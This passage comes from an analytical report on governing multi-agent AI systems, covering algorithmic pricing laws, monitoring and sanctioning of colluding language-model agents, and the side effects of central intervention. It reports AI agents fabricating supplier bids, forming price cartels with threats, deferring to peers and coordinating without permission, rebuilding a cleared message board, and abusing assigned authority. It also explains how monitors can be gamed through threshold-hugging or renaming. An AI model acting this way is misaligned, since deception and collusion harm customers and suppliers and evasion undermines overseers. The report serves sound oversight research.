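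Platforms also control information that affects prices. Hickok (2024) simulated a platform that uses what it knows about demand to recommend prices to sellers' algorithms, and found that the recommendations reduced average consumer surplus by 31%. To maximise consumer surplus, Gur, Macnamara and colleagues (2019) designed promotion policies that stop a seller from learning how much a prominent position is worth. Both studies suggest that telling sellers less can help customers, but neither tests what happens when sellers cannot see one another's prices.

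Making prices less visible to customers as well as sellers can leave customers worse off. If a platform published only price bands, a customer could not find the cheapest seller within a band, and a seller would gain fewer sales from a small price cut. Delayed prices could also mislead customers about what they would pay. A platform could try to hide prices from sellers alone, but a seller can look up a rival's price by posing as a customer. Slowing sellers' own price changes would avoid that problem, but prices would adjust more slowly when supply or demand shifts. For most public marketplaces, a display rule that rewards price cuts looks like the better first choice, because it relies on customers seeing prices and has more direct evidence behind it.

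### State laws on shared pricing software

Legislators can change the rules for a whole market, including platforms that would rather not act. Two US state laws passed in 2025 deal with software that several competitors use to set prices. This is a narrower problem than learning agents that collude independently.

California's AB 325 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to all industries. It regulates any "common pricing algorithm", which Cleary Gottlieb's *California’s Antitrust Law Amendments Kick In, Targeting Algorithmic Pricing* describes as one that has at least two users and relies on competitors' data. Even public data counts, according to Alston & Bird (2025). The law prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing others to adopt the prices the algorithm recommends.

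The law does not ban high prices themselves. Mondaq's *California Passes Broad Limits on Common Pricing Algorithms* notes that a violation requires a conspiracy or coercion, so the law may ban little that was not already illegal. Two sellers whose separate programs learn to keep prices high would probably fall outside it, because they share neither an algorithm nor an agreement. If both used the same language model and gave it each other's prices, the model might count as a common algorithm, but a claimant would still need to prove a conspiracy or coercion.

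AB 325 makes it easier to start a case. According to the California Legislature's analysis, a complaint only has to make a conspiracy plausible and need not allege facts that tend to rule out independent action. This could help a claimant who has seen suspicious prices but not the software's records. Morgan Lewis' *California's Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Amendments to the Cartwright Act Take Effect* (2026) says it is uncertain whether federal courts will apply the easier standard.

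HSF Kramer's *New York’s Prohibition on Algorithmic Rental Pricing Programs Goes Into Effect* (2025) reports that New York's law took effect on 15 December 2025 and covers only residential rents. One provision prohibits helping landlords agree not to compete, including by licensing software that coordinates them. Another treats a landlord as having made an unlawful agreement if the landlord knowingly or recklessly sets rents on the recommendation of such software.

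The second provision restricted more independent conduct than California's law. A federal court read it as banning a landlord from following the advice of a consultant who had used software to analyse public rents. On 29 September 2026, the court temporarily barred New York's attorney general from enforcing it. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up A First Amendment Test* (2026) explains that the judge regarded the software's recommendations as commercial speech and called the decision a "close call".

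The provision against those who help landlords coordinate remains in force, and private claimants can still sue under the blocked provision, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Court Partially Blocks New York’s Algorithmic Rent-Pricing Law* (2026). The attorney general asked the court on 14 October to lift the order. RealPage, the software company that brought the case, was opposing that request in late October, according to Monterose's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law* (2026).

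A newer New Jersey law, due to take effect on 1 July 2027, may be harder to challenge on the same grounds because it focuses on competitors' non-public data. It also bars software providers from facilitating parallel pricing among landlords, and enforcing this ban may not require proof that the landlords agreed. But the ban applies only when one provider serves several landlords, so it would probably not cover landlords whose separate programs learned to match one another's public rents.

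## Monitoring and sanctioning language-model agents

A planner can also leave a market's rules alone, monitor the agents, and penalise them when the evidence points to collusion. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested this on language-model agents that ran competing firms, comparing automatic penalties with a written ban on collusion and with no intervention.

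### How two firms divide a market

The test builds on *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, in which two firms can each make two products, A and B. In this *Cournot game*, firms choose how much to make, and the total determines each product's price:

price = 100 − (total units of that product) / 2

Firm 1 makes A for 40 per unit and B for 50, while firm 2's costs are the other way round. At the Nash equilibrium, each firm makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and both products sell for 63.3. Under *market division*, each firm instead makes only its cheaper product and limits itself to 60 units, which raises the price of both products to 70 and each firm's profit from 1,444 to 1,800 per round.

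The agents played 50 rounds and could not communicate. They saw recent market data and their own notes, but not their rival's profits. Many of the six models tested divided the markets, though only a few also restricted output enough to hurt customers. In one run with GPT-4.1, each product ended up with a single seller, and consumer surplus was 73% of its competitive level. Firms also divided the markets when their costs were nearly equal, at 49 and 50.

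The researchers report that firms never returned to a market they had left, although returning briefly would have been profitable. For example, if a rival makes 60 units, a firm could add 200 to its profit by making 20. They infer that the agents expected retaliation, and one agent warned of it in its notes, but they did not check this with a deviation test. In its notes, a Claude agent also described plans to re-enter a market, so not every agent accepted the division as permanent.

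### Three regimes

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in six pairings, three with the same model on both sides and three with different models. They ran each pairing 15 times under each regime, for 90 runs per regime:

- No governance: the prompt tells each firm to maximise its long-run profit.
- Written prohibition: the prompt also bans coordinating output, dividing markets and restricting output to raise prices. It warns that someone may be monitoring the firms, but breaking the ban has no consequences.
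- Governance graph: a public document lists the states a firm can be in, the evidence that moves it between them, the sanctions and the ways back. Software makes only the moves on the list and records each one in a permanent log.

The governance graph relies on deterrence, so the chance of a sanction multiplied by its cost must at least equal the extra profit from collusion. In the example above, dividing the market earns each firm an extra 356 per round. A fine of 35% of profit would cost 630, so it deters a firm only if the firm expects to pay it in at least 56% of rounds. If the fine takes the whole profit, the firm needs to expect it in only 20% of rounds.

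### One case from detection to restoration

Suppose each firm makes 80 units of its cheaper product and 5 of the other. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report that firms often settled near this split in the first version of the earlier experiment. The graph would handle the case as follows:

1. Market data: the system publishes quantities, prices and market shares. Each firm sells 94% of its main product.
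2. Detection: a program called the Oracle applies fixed thresholds to this data, without using a language model. It looks for firms that change output together, outputs that stay unusually similar, products with a dominant seller, and firms that concentrate on one product. The last two signs are present here, so it opens a case.
3. Warning: a second program, the Controller, checks that the graph allows the move and places the firm under review. Both firms read about this in their next prompt, along with advice to diversify. The warning costs nothing.
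4. Fines: if the firm continues, it loses 35% of its profit for the round, then 75%, then 100%. With a profit of 1,438, the fines would be 503, 1,078 and 1,438.
5. Suspension: a firm that persists for long enough must stop production for a fixed period, such as five rounds. With only two firms, this leaves customers with a single seller.
6. Restoration: two clean rounds earn the firm a credit, which it can use to lower its fine by one level. Relief also requires less concentrated markets, roughly the level at which the leading firm sells 77% of a product. The firm then has a short spell as "rehabilitated" before it returns to good standing. New evidence during that spell puts it back under review.

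### What the penalties changed

The researchers score each run from tier 0 (no evidence of collusion) to tier 4 (severe collusion). To set the tier, they compare each firm's specialisation and each product's concentration with their levels at the Nash equilibrium, where a firm puts 64% of its output into its cheaper product. If the two firms mirror each other, tier 2 begins when that share passes 67%, tier 3 at 74% and tier 4 at 84%.

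| | No governance | Written prohibition | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Tier 4 (severe) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The graph lowered the mean tier in all six pairings. Firms with different models divided the markets about as much as firms with the same model, so mixing models did not help here, although it had helped with herding in Johnson's experiment.

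The written prohibition had little effect overall. It lowered the mean tier in four pairings and raised it in two, including from 2.93 to 3.60 when both firms used GPT-5 Mini. This agrees with what Huang and colleagues found about unenforced warnings. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues conclude that prohibitions do not reliably constrain agents under pressure to optimise. But they tested only one wording, and another might work better.

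Firms under the graph also learned their current status every round and read that they should diversify, whereas firms under the prohibition were never told whether they were breaking it. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the fines from the effect of this feedback. A fourth regime with the same notices but no fines would have separated the two.

The threat of sanctions was not enough to keep most firms compliant. The system issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, nearly five fines per run, and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. It suspended firms only 12 times and refused another 244 requests for suspension because the suspected coordination had not lasted long enough. Firms earned only 30 credits, so few of them recovered this way.

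### Whether a lower tier means less harm

The Oracle penalises specialisation and concentration, and the tiers measure the same two things. The experiment therefore shows that firms did less of what the system penalised. It doesn't show that customers were better off, and the game's own formulas imply that the two can come apart:

| Each firm's output (cheaper product, other product) | Price | Profit per firm | Consumer surplus | Tier |
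|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47, 27 (competition) | 63.3 | 1,444 | – | 0 |
| 60, 0 | 70.0 | 1,800 | −33% | 4 |
| 80, 5 | 57.5 | 1,438 | +34% | 4 |
| 30, 30 | 70.0 | 1,500 | −33% | 0 |

In the third row, the firms specialise but produce so much that customers pay less than they would under competition, yet the run still counts as severe collusion. In the last row, the firms share both markets evenly and restrict output, which costs customers as much as full market division but scores as no evidence of collusion. The Oracle might detect that the outputs stayed too similar, but the tier would not change. Penalties on specialisation could push firms towards this form of collusion.

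The profit figures raise a similar doubt. Without governance, the two firms together earned an average of 79,829 per run, about what they would earn from 28 rounds of competition. If the runs lasted 50 rounds, like those in the earlier experiment, the firms earned 45% less than they would have by competing. That would suggest they were often making costly mistakes rather than successfully keeping prices high. The study reports a "profit excess" of 26.6, apparently by comparing the profit from a whole run with the competitive profit from a single round. Under the graph, total profit fell to 66,815, partly because firms paid fines.

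The researchers also built the system they were testing. They used pilot runs to choose its settings, based on how well each reduced severe market division, then fixed the settings and collected new data. This prevents a lucky pilot from counting as a result, but the design was still suited to this market and this score. A planner who wants to use such a graph should measure prices and consumer surplus separately from the signs that trigger sanctions, and should also test the graph with more than two firms. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues list that test as future work, along with firms that can communicate.

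### Grading behaviour by probability

Agents can learn to stay just on the permitted side of a fixed threshold. *Soft-Label Governance for Distributional Safety in Multi-Agent Systems* (Aiersilan and Savitt, 2026) studies this problem with a simulator called SWARM, which gives each interaction a probability of being beneficial instead of labelling it good or bad.

The simulator first calculates a score v between −1 and 1. Progress on the task makes up 40% of the score. Repeated work, failed checks and the other agent's engagement make up 20% each. The probability is then

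p = 1 / (1 + e^(−2v))

A score of 0.2 gives a probability p of 60% that the interaction is good. *Toxicity* is the average of 1 − p over the interactions that agents accept, so this interaction counts as 0.4 in the average, whereas a simple "good" label would count as 0. Even a perfect score gives a p of only 88%, so toxicity never falls below 0.12. Aiersilan and Savitt acknowledge that they have not calibrated these probabilities against human judgements.

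They then varied one intervention at a time. Welfare is the agents' total payoff. The last row comes from a simulation with different settings, so its levels are not comparable with the others:

| Intervention | Change | Toxicity | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze toxic agents | limit lowered from 0.80 to 0.35 | 0.327 → 0.300 | 147 → 109 |
| Freeze toxic agents | limit lowered from 0.35 to 0.20 | 0.300 → 0.335 | 109 → 38 |
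| Tax interactions | 0% to 30% | 0.294 → 0.313 | 136 → 72 |
| Audit at random | 0% to 50% of interactions | 0.299 → 0.300 | 112 → 107 |
| Let reputation fade | 0% to 30% per period | 0.292 → 0.303 | 118 → 108 |
| Charge agents for harm | nothing to the full amount each | 0.315 → 0.315 | 262 → −68 |

Only freezing reduced toxicity, and only at a moderate limit, where it cut toxicity by 8% and welfare by 26%. Freezing removes agents, while audits, taxes and charges work only if agents change their behaviour to avoid them. Most agents in these simulations followed fixed scripts and could not do that. The results therefore measure the losses the interventions caused, but provide little evidence about whether audits or fines would deter agents that learn. In a companion simulation, charging for harm and adjusting which interactions agents accepted lowered toxicity by 34%.

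The fall in welfare to −68 is also partly due to how the welfare figure counts harm. Although the harm was the same in all three cases, the figure leaves it out when agents pay nothing for it, counts it twice when both parties to an interaction pay in full, and counts it once when each pays half. Welfare is 97 when each pays half.

Aiersilan and Savitt's main claim is that strict governance reduced welfare by 40% without making the group safer. But the strictly governed group also had an extra opportunistic agent and an adversarial one, and its interactions had different payoffs than those in the group it was compared with. The two groups' equal toxicity might therefore mean that the rules offset the damage from the worse agents.

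The simulations didn't vary collusion detection or *staking*, which requires agents to leave a deposit that they lose if they break the rules. The developers' page for SWARM calls collusion detection the critical lever across 11 scenarios, but the published comparisons of single interventions can't confirm this.

Probabilities alone did not stop agents from gaming the rules. In one scenario, agents scripted to stay just inside the freezing limit helped produce the highest welfare of any scenario (355), with a toxicity of 0.353, but the group failed the researchers' safety criteria in every run. A graded score can reveal such agents, but they can still avoid a sanction that begins at a single threshold. If sanctions rose gradually with the score, they would gain less by stopping just short of the limit.

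The score can also penalise harmless behaviour. Claude agents with explicit safety instructions scored slightly worse than others because the simulator treated their cautious language as less cooperative, so a planner who based fines on this score would penalise agents for being cautious.

### Measures borrowed from human institutions

Governments have fought cartels for far longer than anyone has monitored AI agents. Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, sort the measures they use into five types and propose a counterpart for each:

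| Type | Human example | Counterpart for AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | The World Bank bars colluding firms from its contracts | Lower rewards, loss of tools or channels, exclusion |
| Leniency and whistleblowing | The first cartel member to confess avoids a fine | Immunity or a bounty for the first agent to report |
| Monitoring and auditing | Regulators screen bids in electricity markets | Logs of messages, actions and memory; random audits |
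| Market design | Auctioneers use sealed bids | Simultaneous hidden choices, delayed information, new entrants |
| Governance | Agencies rotate staff so that they don't grow too close to an industry | Independent overseers, staged deployment, human power to shut agents down |

Their work is conceptual, so the table lists options to test. They do cite one simulation in which a large enough penalty for above-average prices brought collusion among Q-learning platforms close to zero.

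Some of these measures conflict. Idowu and colleagues suggest changing agents' names regularly so that they can't form lasting partnerships, but reputations and repeat penalties depend on stable identities. A planner could resolve this by hiding agents' identities from one another while keeping its own permanent record of them. Restricting communication can also make it harder for agents to report collusion, unless they have a private channel to the planner.

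### Leniency for informers

Leniency breaks up human cartels by making members race to confess, because each knows that another could reveal the cartel to avoid a fine. The truck maker MAN avoided a fine of about €1.2 billion by revealing a cartel to the European Commission, which fined other members €2.93 billion.

Idowu and colleagues describe a version for pricing agents, proposed by Banerjee. If one seller cuts its price and its rivals cut theirs to punish it, the platform reimburses the first seller for its lost revenue. Sellers then have no reason to fear punishment, so in theory they return to competitive prices at once and the platform never has to pay. Like the conditional payments described earlier, the offer covers a loss that it also makes rare. But it can help only if fear of retaliation keeps prices high.

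An agent may also have no agreement to report. For example, no entry in a Q-learning seller's table represents one. A language-model agent can write a report, but its account of why it chose a price may be wrong, so the planner would have to check it against logs. Agents could also file false reports to get their competitors fined. If investigating each report takes substantial resources, enough false ones could overwhelm the system.

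Partners could exploit the scheme by repeatedly colluding and then reporting each other. Suppose two agents with the same owner earn 2,000 from collusion before one reports the other. If the reporter gets immunity and its partner pays a fine of 500, the owner keeps 1,500, plus any bounty. To make this unprofitable, the fine has to exceed everything the group has gained since the last report, plus any bounty.

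### Attribution and identity

A planner has to decide who is responsible before it can punish anyone. Market division takes two firms, yet a published notice from one GPT-5 Mini run shows firm 2 facing a penalty rate of 100% while firm 1 was in good standing. Firm 2 had paid 3,028 in fines, the latest in round 11, and was still under penalty in round 25 without a clean round. Firm 1 may have diversified first, but the notice alone doesn't show which firm caused the division or which failed to end it.

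Similar behaviour is weak evidence of coordination among copies of one model. Even full access to a model's internal values may not show whether it meant to coordinate. Idowu and colleagues suggest replaying past episodes under changed conditions. A planner could replace one agent at a time, or cut off a channel, and see whether the pattern persists. If it disappears only when one agent is replaced, the pattern probably depends on that agent. If it persists through every replacement, the cause may lie in the shared model or in the market's rules, and sanctions on individual agents would be misplaced. The planner would then have to choose whether to sanction the model's developer, the company that deployed it or the operator of the platform.

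Lasting penalties also require a lasting identity, which AI agents lack. An owner can replace a banned "Model A" with a "Model A.1" that differs by 1%, and no accepted standard determines whether this is a new agent. If one of 100 copies of an agent colludes, banning only that copy leaves 99 others that may behave the same way, while banning them all punishes owners whose agents did nothing wrong.

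If an owner wipes a language-model agent's memory, the agent can't learn from its past penalties. The governance graph partly avoids this problem because the system keeps each firm's record and includes the firm's status in every prompt. But the firms in that study kept the same names throughout, and the study's cryptographic fingerprints, which identify the version of the rules in force, would not reveal that a sanctioned firm had returned under a new name.

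A planner can reduce the incentive to rename agents by holding their owners responsible and requiring a deposit for each new identity. The deposit has to exceed what an agent could gain before the planner catches it. In the governance-graph runs where the system took action, the first sanction took effect after about five rounds on average. Five rounds of full market division would earn a firm about 1,800 more than competition would. With a smaller deposit, an owner could profit by colluding, abandoning the name and starting again. But a deposit that large could keep out honest newcomers with little money, which would leave the existing firms with fewer competitors.

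## How central intervention can do harm

A planner that can move a whole group out of a bad outcome can also move it into one. Sometimes the cause is a mistake, such as choosing a poor measure. In other cases the correction works as intended but causes a different failure, as happened when developers trained agents to resist exploitation.

### A better score and a worse outcome

A planner can rarely observe the outcome it is meant to improve, so it optimises a measurable proxy. Suppose a planner is meant to increase the useful work done by a system that can process 1,000 jobs a day. Agents submit 2,000 a day, so the system accepts half of them. If the planner rewards agents for a high acceptance rate and they respond by submitting only 100 jobs a day, the rate rises from 50% to 100% but the work done falls by 90%.

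The planner's search can cause the same problem even if the agents don't react. Suppose one rule has a true benefit of 10 and a score of 10, while another has a true benefit of 6 and a score of 12. A planner that picks the highest score chooses the worse rule, and the more rules it tries, the more likely it is to find one whose score exceeds its true benefit.

The governance graph calculations in the previous section show that a good score can accompany a bad outcome. Two firms that restricted output evenly would have scored as free of collusion, even though their customers would have lost as much as under full market division. Nobody has observed firms doing this in response to the graph, but other scores have rewarded bad behaviour in practice. Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business built by Andon Labs, scores language models by their final bank balance. According to TechRepublic's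 *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026), Claude Opus 5 set a record average balance of $11,182 while fabricating supplier bids. A company that chose its agents by this score alone would favour one that lies to suppliers.

The problem remains without a planner, because each agent then maximises its own earnings, which don't include the effects on others. A planner can at least keep a second measure, such as consumer surplus, solely to check the results. Once it starts rewarding agents for that measure, it needs another one for checking.

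### Who chooses the target

Steering works equally well towards bad equilibria. In the stag hunt, a planner can move a group to stag by paying 3.5 to any agent that hunts stag alone. To move the group to hare, it can pay 1.5 to any agent that hunts hare while its partner hunts stag. Hare then earns 3 + 1.5p and stag earns 4p, so hare is better whatever share p of partners hunt stag. Under the growth rule used earlier, the two schemes compare as follows:

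| | Steering to stag | Steering to hare |
|---|---|---|
| Share hunting stag at the start | 10% | 99% |
| Share hunting stag after 29 rounds | 99% | under 1% |
| Total payment per agent | about 14 | about 3.6 |
| Each agent's earnings per round at the target, before payments | 4 | 3 |

The harmful scheme costs about a quarter as much because agents need less persuasion to choose hare, the safer action. Someone who profits when the group does badly could therefore afford to outspend a well-meaning planner.

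A self-interested agent may also try to take the planner's role. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices.

An honest planner still has to decide whose interests count. In the game of Chicken described earlier, either agent can be the lone defector, which earns 3.5 while its partner earns 2. A planner that wants an equilibrium with high total earnings has no reason to prefer one of these outcomes, but whichever it chooses, one agent earns 1.5 less per round than it would in the other. Asking the agents to approve the target would help here, but it would not be enough in a market, where sellers would approve the monopoly price.

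One safeguard is to keep the operator of the system from also choosing its target. The people affected, including customers, would approve a published target, and the operator would keep a record of payments that outsiders could check against that target. This would not settle disagreements over the target, but it would make the target harder to change in secret.

### One fault that reaches every agent

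Suppose 100 sellers each run their own pricing software, and each program has an independent 1% chance of a serious fault on any day. On average one program fails each day, and the chance that ten or more fail on the same day is well below one in a million. If a single planner with the same 1% chance of a fault sets all 100 prices instead, the average is still one faulty price a day, but all 100 prices are wrong at once on about one day in a hundred.

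In the experiments by Brero and colleagues, a fixed maximum price shut every seller out of the market at once when costs rose. Sellers that set their own limits would probably not all have made the same mistake.

Removing the planner does not guarantee that agents will act independently, however, because copies of one model tend to make the same choices. Anderson adds that agents often share an environment, such as a company's code repository, and that a single feature of that environment could make many of them misbehave at once. He recommends monitoring a group with a different model from the one the agents run on, ideally one from a different model family.

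A planner built on the same model as the agents may fail in the same situations they do, which is when they need it most. It helps to limit how much the planner can change in one step, and to give the agents a safe default for when its instructions stop or make no sense.

### Agents in positions of authority

A planner may itself be a group of language-model agents. In *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, S P and Kumaraguru (2026) studied how such agents use authority by giving them the roles of government institutions, such as a treasury, a parliament or a central bank, with goals and powers suited to each role. A separate program passed on the agents' messages and worked out the results of their actions without suggesting any wrongdoing.

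The researchers compared three ways of arranging authority. Their names are labels for simplified templates and do not describe real countries:

- "Communist": 21 agents under a concentrated executive with central economic planning.
- "Socialist": 23 agents with an elected parliament, a constitutional court, and a formal role for labour organisations.
- "Federal": 28 agents with separate executive, legislative and judicial branches, based on the United States.

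A language model from another developer then looked for abuses of power for private benefit, such as bribery, falsified records and blocked audits. It judged 28,112 passages of transcript. The table gives the share of runs with at least one passage that passed its threshold for corruption, based on 8 to 12 runs per cell:

| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 87.5% | 30% | 75% |
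| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40% | 10% | 80% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

S P and Kumaraguru conclude that the structure of authority matters more than the choice of model, except for models that fail almost everywhere. The table supports this for GPT-5 mini and Claude, which average 64% and 43%, while the averages for the three structures range from 20% to 78%. But the choice of model matters more when the averages include every model except Qwen3.5 4B, which failed on every measure. The models then range from 43% to 100%, and the structures only from 62% to 87%.

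The study also does not show that concentrated power is always worse. Claude broke the rules in more runs under separated branches than under a concentrated executive, although with ten runs each, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. The gap between Claude's results under the socialist and federal templates is too large for chance to be a likely explanation. However, the templates differ in many ways, so the results do not show which feature helped.

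People who checked 200 passages agreed with 82% of the judge's accusations, and the judge caught 74% of the cases they identified. The researchers saw a similar pattern when they removed the political labels in extra runs with GPT-5 mini. They report that light safeguards reduced risk in some settings but did not reliably prevent severe failures. However, their record of completed runs lists none for the planned comparison of safeguards. The main lesson for now is that good behaviour under one structure does not carry over to another, so a planner should test agents in the exact roles it intends to give them.

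### Suppressing useful cooperation

Whether cooperation counts as collusion depends as much on the setting as on the behaviour, so a monitor that checks only for coordinated action will also flag legitimate teamwork.

If collusion is rare, even an accurate monitor can flag more harmless groups than colluding ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 groups are colluding, and the monitor flags 90% of them and 10% of the rest. It flags 45 colluding groups and 95 harmless ones. If the planner breaks up every flagged group, about two thirds of the groups it breaks up will be harmless.

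Closing communication channels can also remove the means of ending a conflict. When Anthropic's agents had incompatible instructions, those that made peace often did so by leaving notes in the shared code, where they apologised for sabotage and explained that their orders clashed. A planner that blocked such notes to prevent collusion might have prolonged the conflict.

Before closing a channel, as before opening one, it is worth asking who would be harmed if the agents agreed. If nobody outside the group would be worse off, the planner can leave the channel open and keep a log.

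### Training agents to resist exploitation

Vending-Bench also provides the best-documented case of a correction that led to another failure. In the single-player version, a model starts with $500 and trades for a year, finding suppliers by email, bargaining with them and setting prices. In Vending-Bench Arena, several models run competing machines and can write to one another.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 explains that the previous model, Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in robustness against adversarial agents. Anthropic found that this training had contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty, and removed it for Opus 4.8. Anderson gives the same explanation for the cartels and threats that Claude models produced in the Arena.

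The change made the model more honest and worse at business. The balances below come from Anthropic's single-player tests and the other comparisons from Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

| | Opus 4.7, with the training | Opus 4.8, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Final balance, maximum reasoning effort | $10,937 | $2,992 |
| Final balance, high reasoning effort | $7,971 | $5,787 |
| Money sent to fraudulent wholesalers | – | about 30 times as much as Opus 4.7 |
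| Prices from suppliers | about half what Opus 4.8 accepted | – |
| Deceptive or power-seeking tactics | present | none found |
| Price-fixing | present | present, but less often |

One run of Opus 4.8 sent more than $9,000 to a supplier for a "membership". The missing training may not explain the whole loss. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 used about five times as many reasoning tokens as Opus 4.7, so it had to condense its memory more than twice as often. At high effort, which is probably the fairer comparison, Opus 4.8's final balance was 27% lower than Opus 4.7's.

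Andon Labs found that the cartels and threats had not disappeared with the training, contrary to what Anderson writes. In one run, Opus 4.8 agreed to fix prices and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34%. It often threatened competitors with a price war if they broke an agreement. When it refused to collude, it seemed to do so to avoid punishment rather than on ethical grounds, so it might collude more readily where it expects no monitoring.

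Results from later models make it harder to blame the cartels on that training alone. In five Arena runs against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 was the only model that proposed fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals and GPT-5.5 never did. In other simulations, Andon Labs counted cartels in 9 of 12 runs with Fable 5 and 4 of 12 with Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

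Models from other developers have also proposed cartels. Reece (2026) quotes a TechCrunch account in which GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its competitors to sell drinks for no less than $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. The evidence for a link between the removed training and dishonesty is therefore stronger than the evidence for a link with cartels. Nobody has published a controlled test comparing two versions of one model that differ only in this training. Anthropic is working on training that would improve the model's business skills while keeping its behaviour ethical.

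### Training agents to defer

Training agents to cooperate can make them too ready to follow other agents. A developer that wants agents to work in teams may train them as *subagents*, which take their tasks from an orchestrating agent. This training rewards them for acting on another agent's messages, so they may later treat a peer's plan as an instruction.

OpenAI partly blames such training for its agents' deference during the attack on Hugging Face (see the first section). This is the company's own explanation of a single incident. Anderson notes that copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 also coordinated without permission, through public code repositories, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute. Anthropic probably uses similar training but has not confirmed this.

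The remedy depends on why agents defer. If deference comes from subagent training, a developer could train agents to obey only an orchestrator whose identity they can verify. That change would do little if agents learn that working together earns more reward in general, which is why Anderson considers this second explanation more worrying.

He also warns about an obvious alternative, rewarding each agent for its own contribution to the team. Agents might then exaggerate what they had done or hide their work so that others could not build on it. Adding a monitor that penalises these tricks could teach agents to conceal them better, since undetected tricks would still earn a reward.

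### Why one level of trust is not enough

Making agents more sceptical can backfire, and Anthropic ran two tests that show why. A planner might try this because exploitation and excessive deference both look like problems of too much trust.

In the first, a listener makes 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it can't see. Four scripted scouts each report on part of that world, and one of them lies at a fixed rate. The parts overlap, so the liar eventually contradicts an honest scout, but nobody tells the listener that a scout may be unreliable. At higher lying rates, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%. These listeners needed to distrust a scout that contradicted the others.

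The second test used the groups of four described earlier, in which the facts known to everyone favour the wrong option. An agent with a decisive fact has to speak up, and the others have to believe it despite an apparent consensus against it. With most of the models, the groups usually failed. In this test, agents needed to give more weight to a source that disagreed with the rest.

A simple calculation shows the conflict. Suppose three sources agree and one dissents, and the dissenter is right half the time. If a listener believes dissenters with probability q, its accuracy is

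½ × q + ½ × (1 − q) = ½

Accuracy is 50% for every q, because a listener that trusts the dissenter more is right more often when the dissenter is right and wrong equally more often when it is lying. If dissenters were right only 20% of the time, a listener that ignored them all would be right in 80% of cases but would miss every correct warning.

To do better, the listener needs to know something about the particular dissenter, such as how often its earlier reports proved false. Anthropic compares this with human institutions such as courts, which discount witnesses who have an interest in the case but protect a lone witness, and reputation, which gives people something to lose by lying. Agents usually meet without a record of each other's past accuracy. A planner could supply one by checking reports against later events and showing each agent how accurate its sources have been, though Anthropic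 did not test this.

Mythos 5 did best in both tests, so a more capable model can improve at both kinds of judgement together. The two conflict when a planner makes an agent more or less trusting in general.

### Whether removing rogue groups selects for persistent ones

Anderson also conjectures that if a planner keeps breaking up groups of misbehaving agents, the groups that survive will tend to be the ones that hide well or re-form. He expects these groups to have more ambitious goals too. His evidence is one episode in the Hugging Face incident, when OpenAI cleared the agents' message board without recognizing what it was and the agents later set it up again.

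Suppose there are 100 rogue groups, of which 90 dissolve when they lose their message board and 10 persistent ones rebuild it. Clearing the message boards once raises the share of persistent groups from 10% to 100%, but only because the total falls from 100 to 10 while the number of persistent groups stays the same. The planner is better off unless the surviving groups then grow or pass on their habits.

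Surviving agents could pass on their behaviour if new agents read their notes, or if transcripts of it entered the training data of later models. Anderson does not expect a large effect from training data, but thinks repeated incidents could reinforce the tendency. A planner that removes a rogue group should therefore also clear its shared files and memory, keep its transcripts out of training, and fix whatever led the agents to form the group. Leaving the group alone would avoid the selection pressure, but would allow the group to continue.

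### The case for central action

Some group failures, such as a bad equilibrium, cannot be fixed by changing any single agent. Hammond and colleagues point out that agents aligned with their owners will still conflict if the owners' interests diverge. Anderson cites a proof by Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond that a group of agents can fail to accept human correction even if each agent in it accepts correction. Anthropic concludes from its own experiments that coordination does not naturally result from greater intelligence or from aligning each agent separately.

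A planner can also act on behalf of people outside the group. Customers take no part in the sellers' learning, so the sellers can learn from one another without considering customers' losses.

### Agents that reward one another

A group whose members bear the consequences themselves may not need a planner. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang and colleagues (2020) let each agent reward the others. An agent learns what to reward by predicting how its reward will change the recipient's learning, and how that change will affect its own returns. Baumann and colleagues' planner looks ahead in the same way, but here every agent does so for itself. In simulations, these agents did much better than standard learners, often by finding a nearly optimal division of labour.

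The prisoner's dilemma from the section on estimated learning rules shows why it can work. Cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives its partner 3, so the partner gains by paying anything between 1 and 3 for it. Suppose each agent pays the other 1.5 for cooperating:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 3 | 1.5 |
| Agent defects | 2.5 | 1 |

Each agent now does better by cooperating, whatever its partner does. When both cooperate, their payments cancel out. No central party chooses the target, and a fault in one agent's payments affects only the agents it deals with.

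The same method can hold a cartel together. In the earlier example of two colluding sellers, each earned 180 per round and could earn 230 by undercutting the other. Suppose each seller pays the other 60 for every round in which the other keeps its price high. The payments cancel while both comply, but a seller that undercuts receives no payment and still owes its rival 60, so it ends up with 170. Undercutting is then unprofitable even for one round, and the sellers don't need to threaten retaliation.

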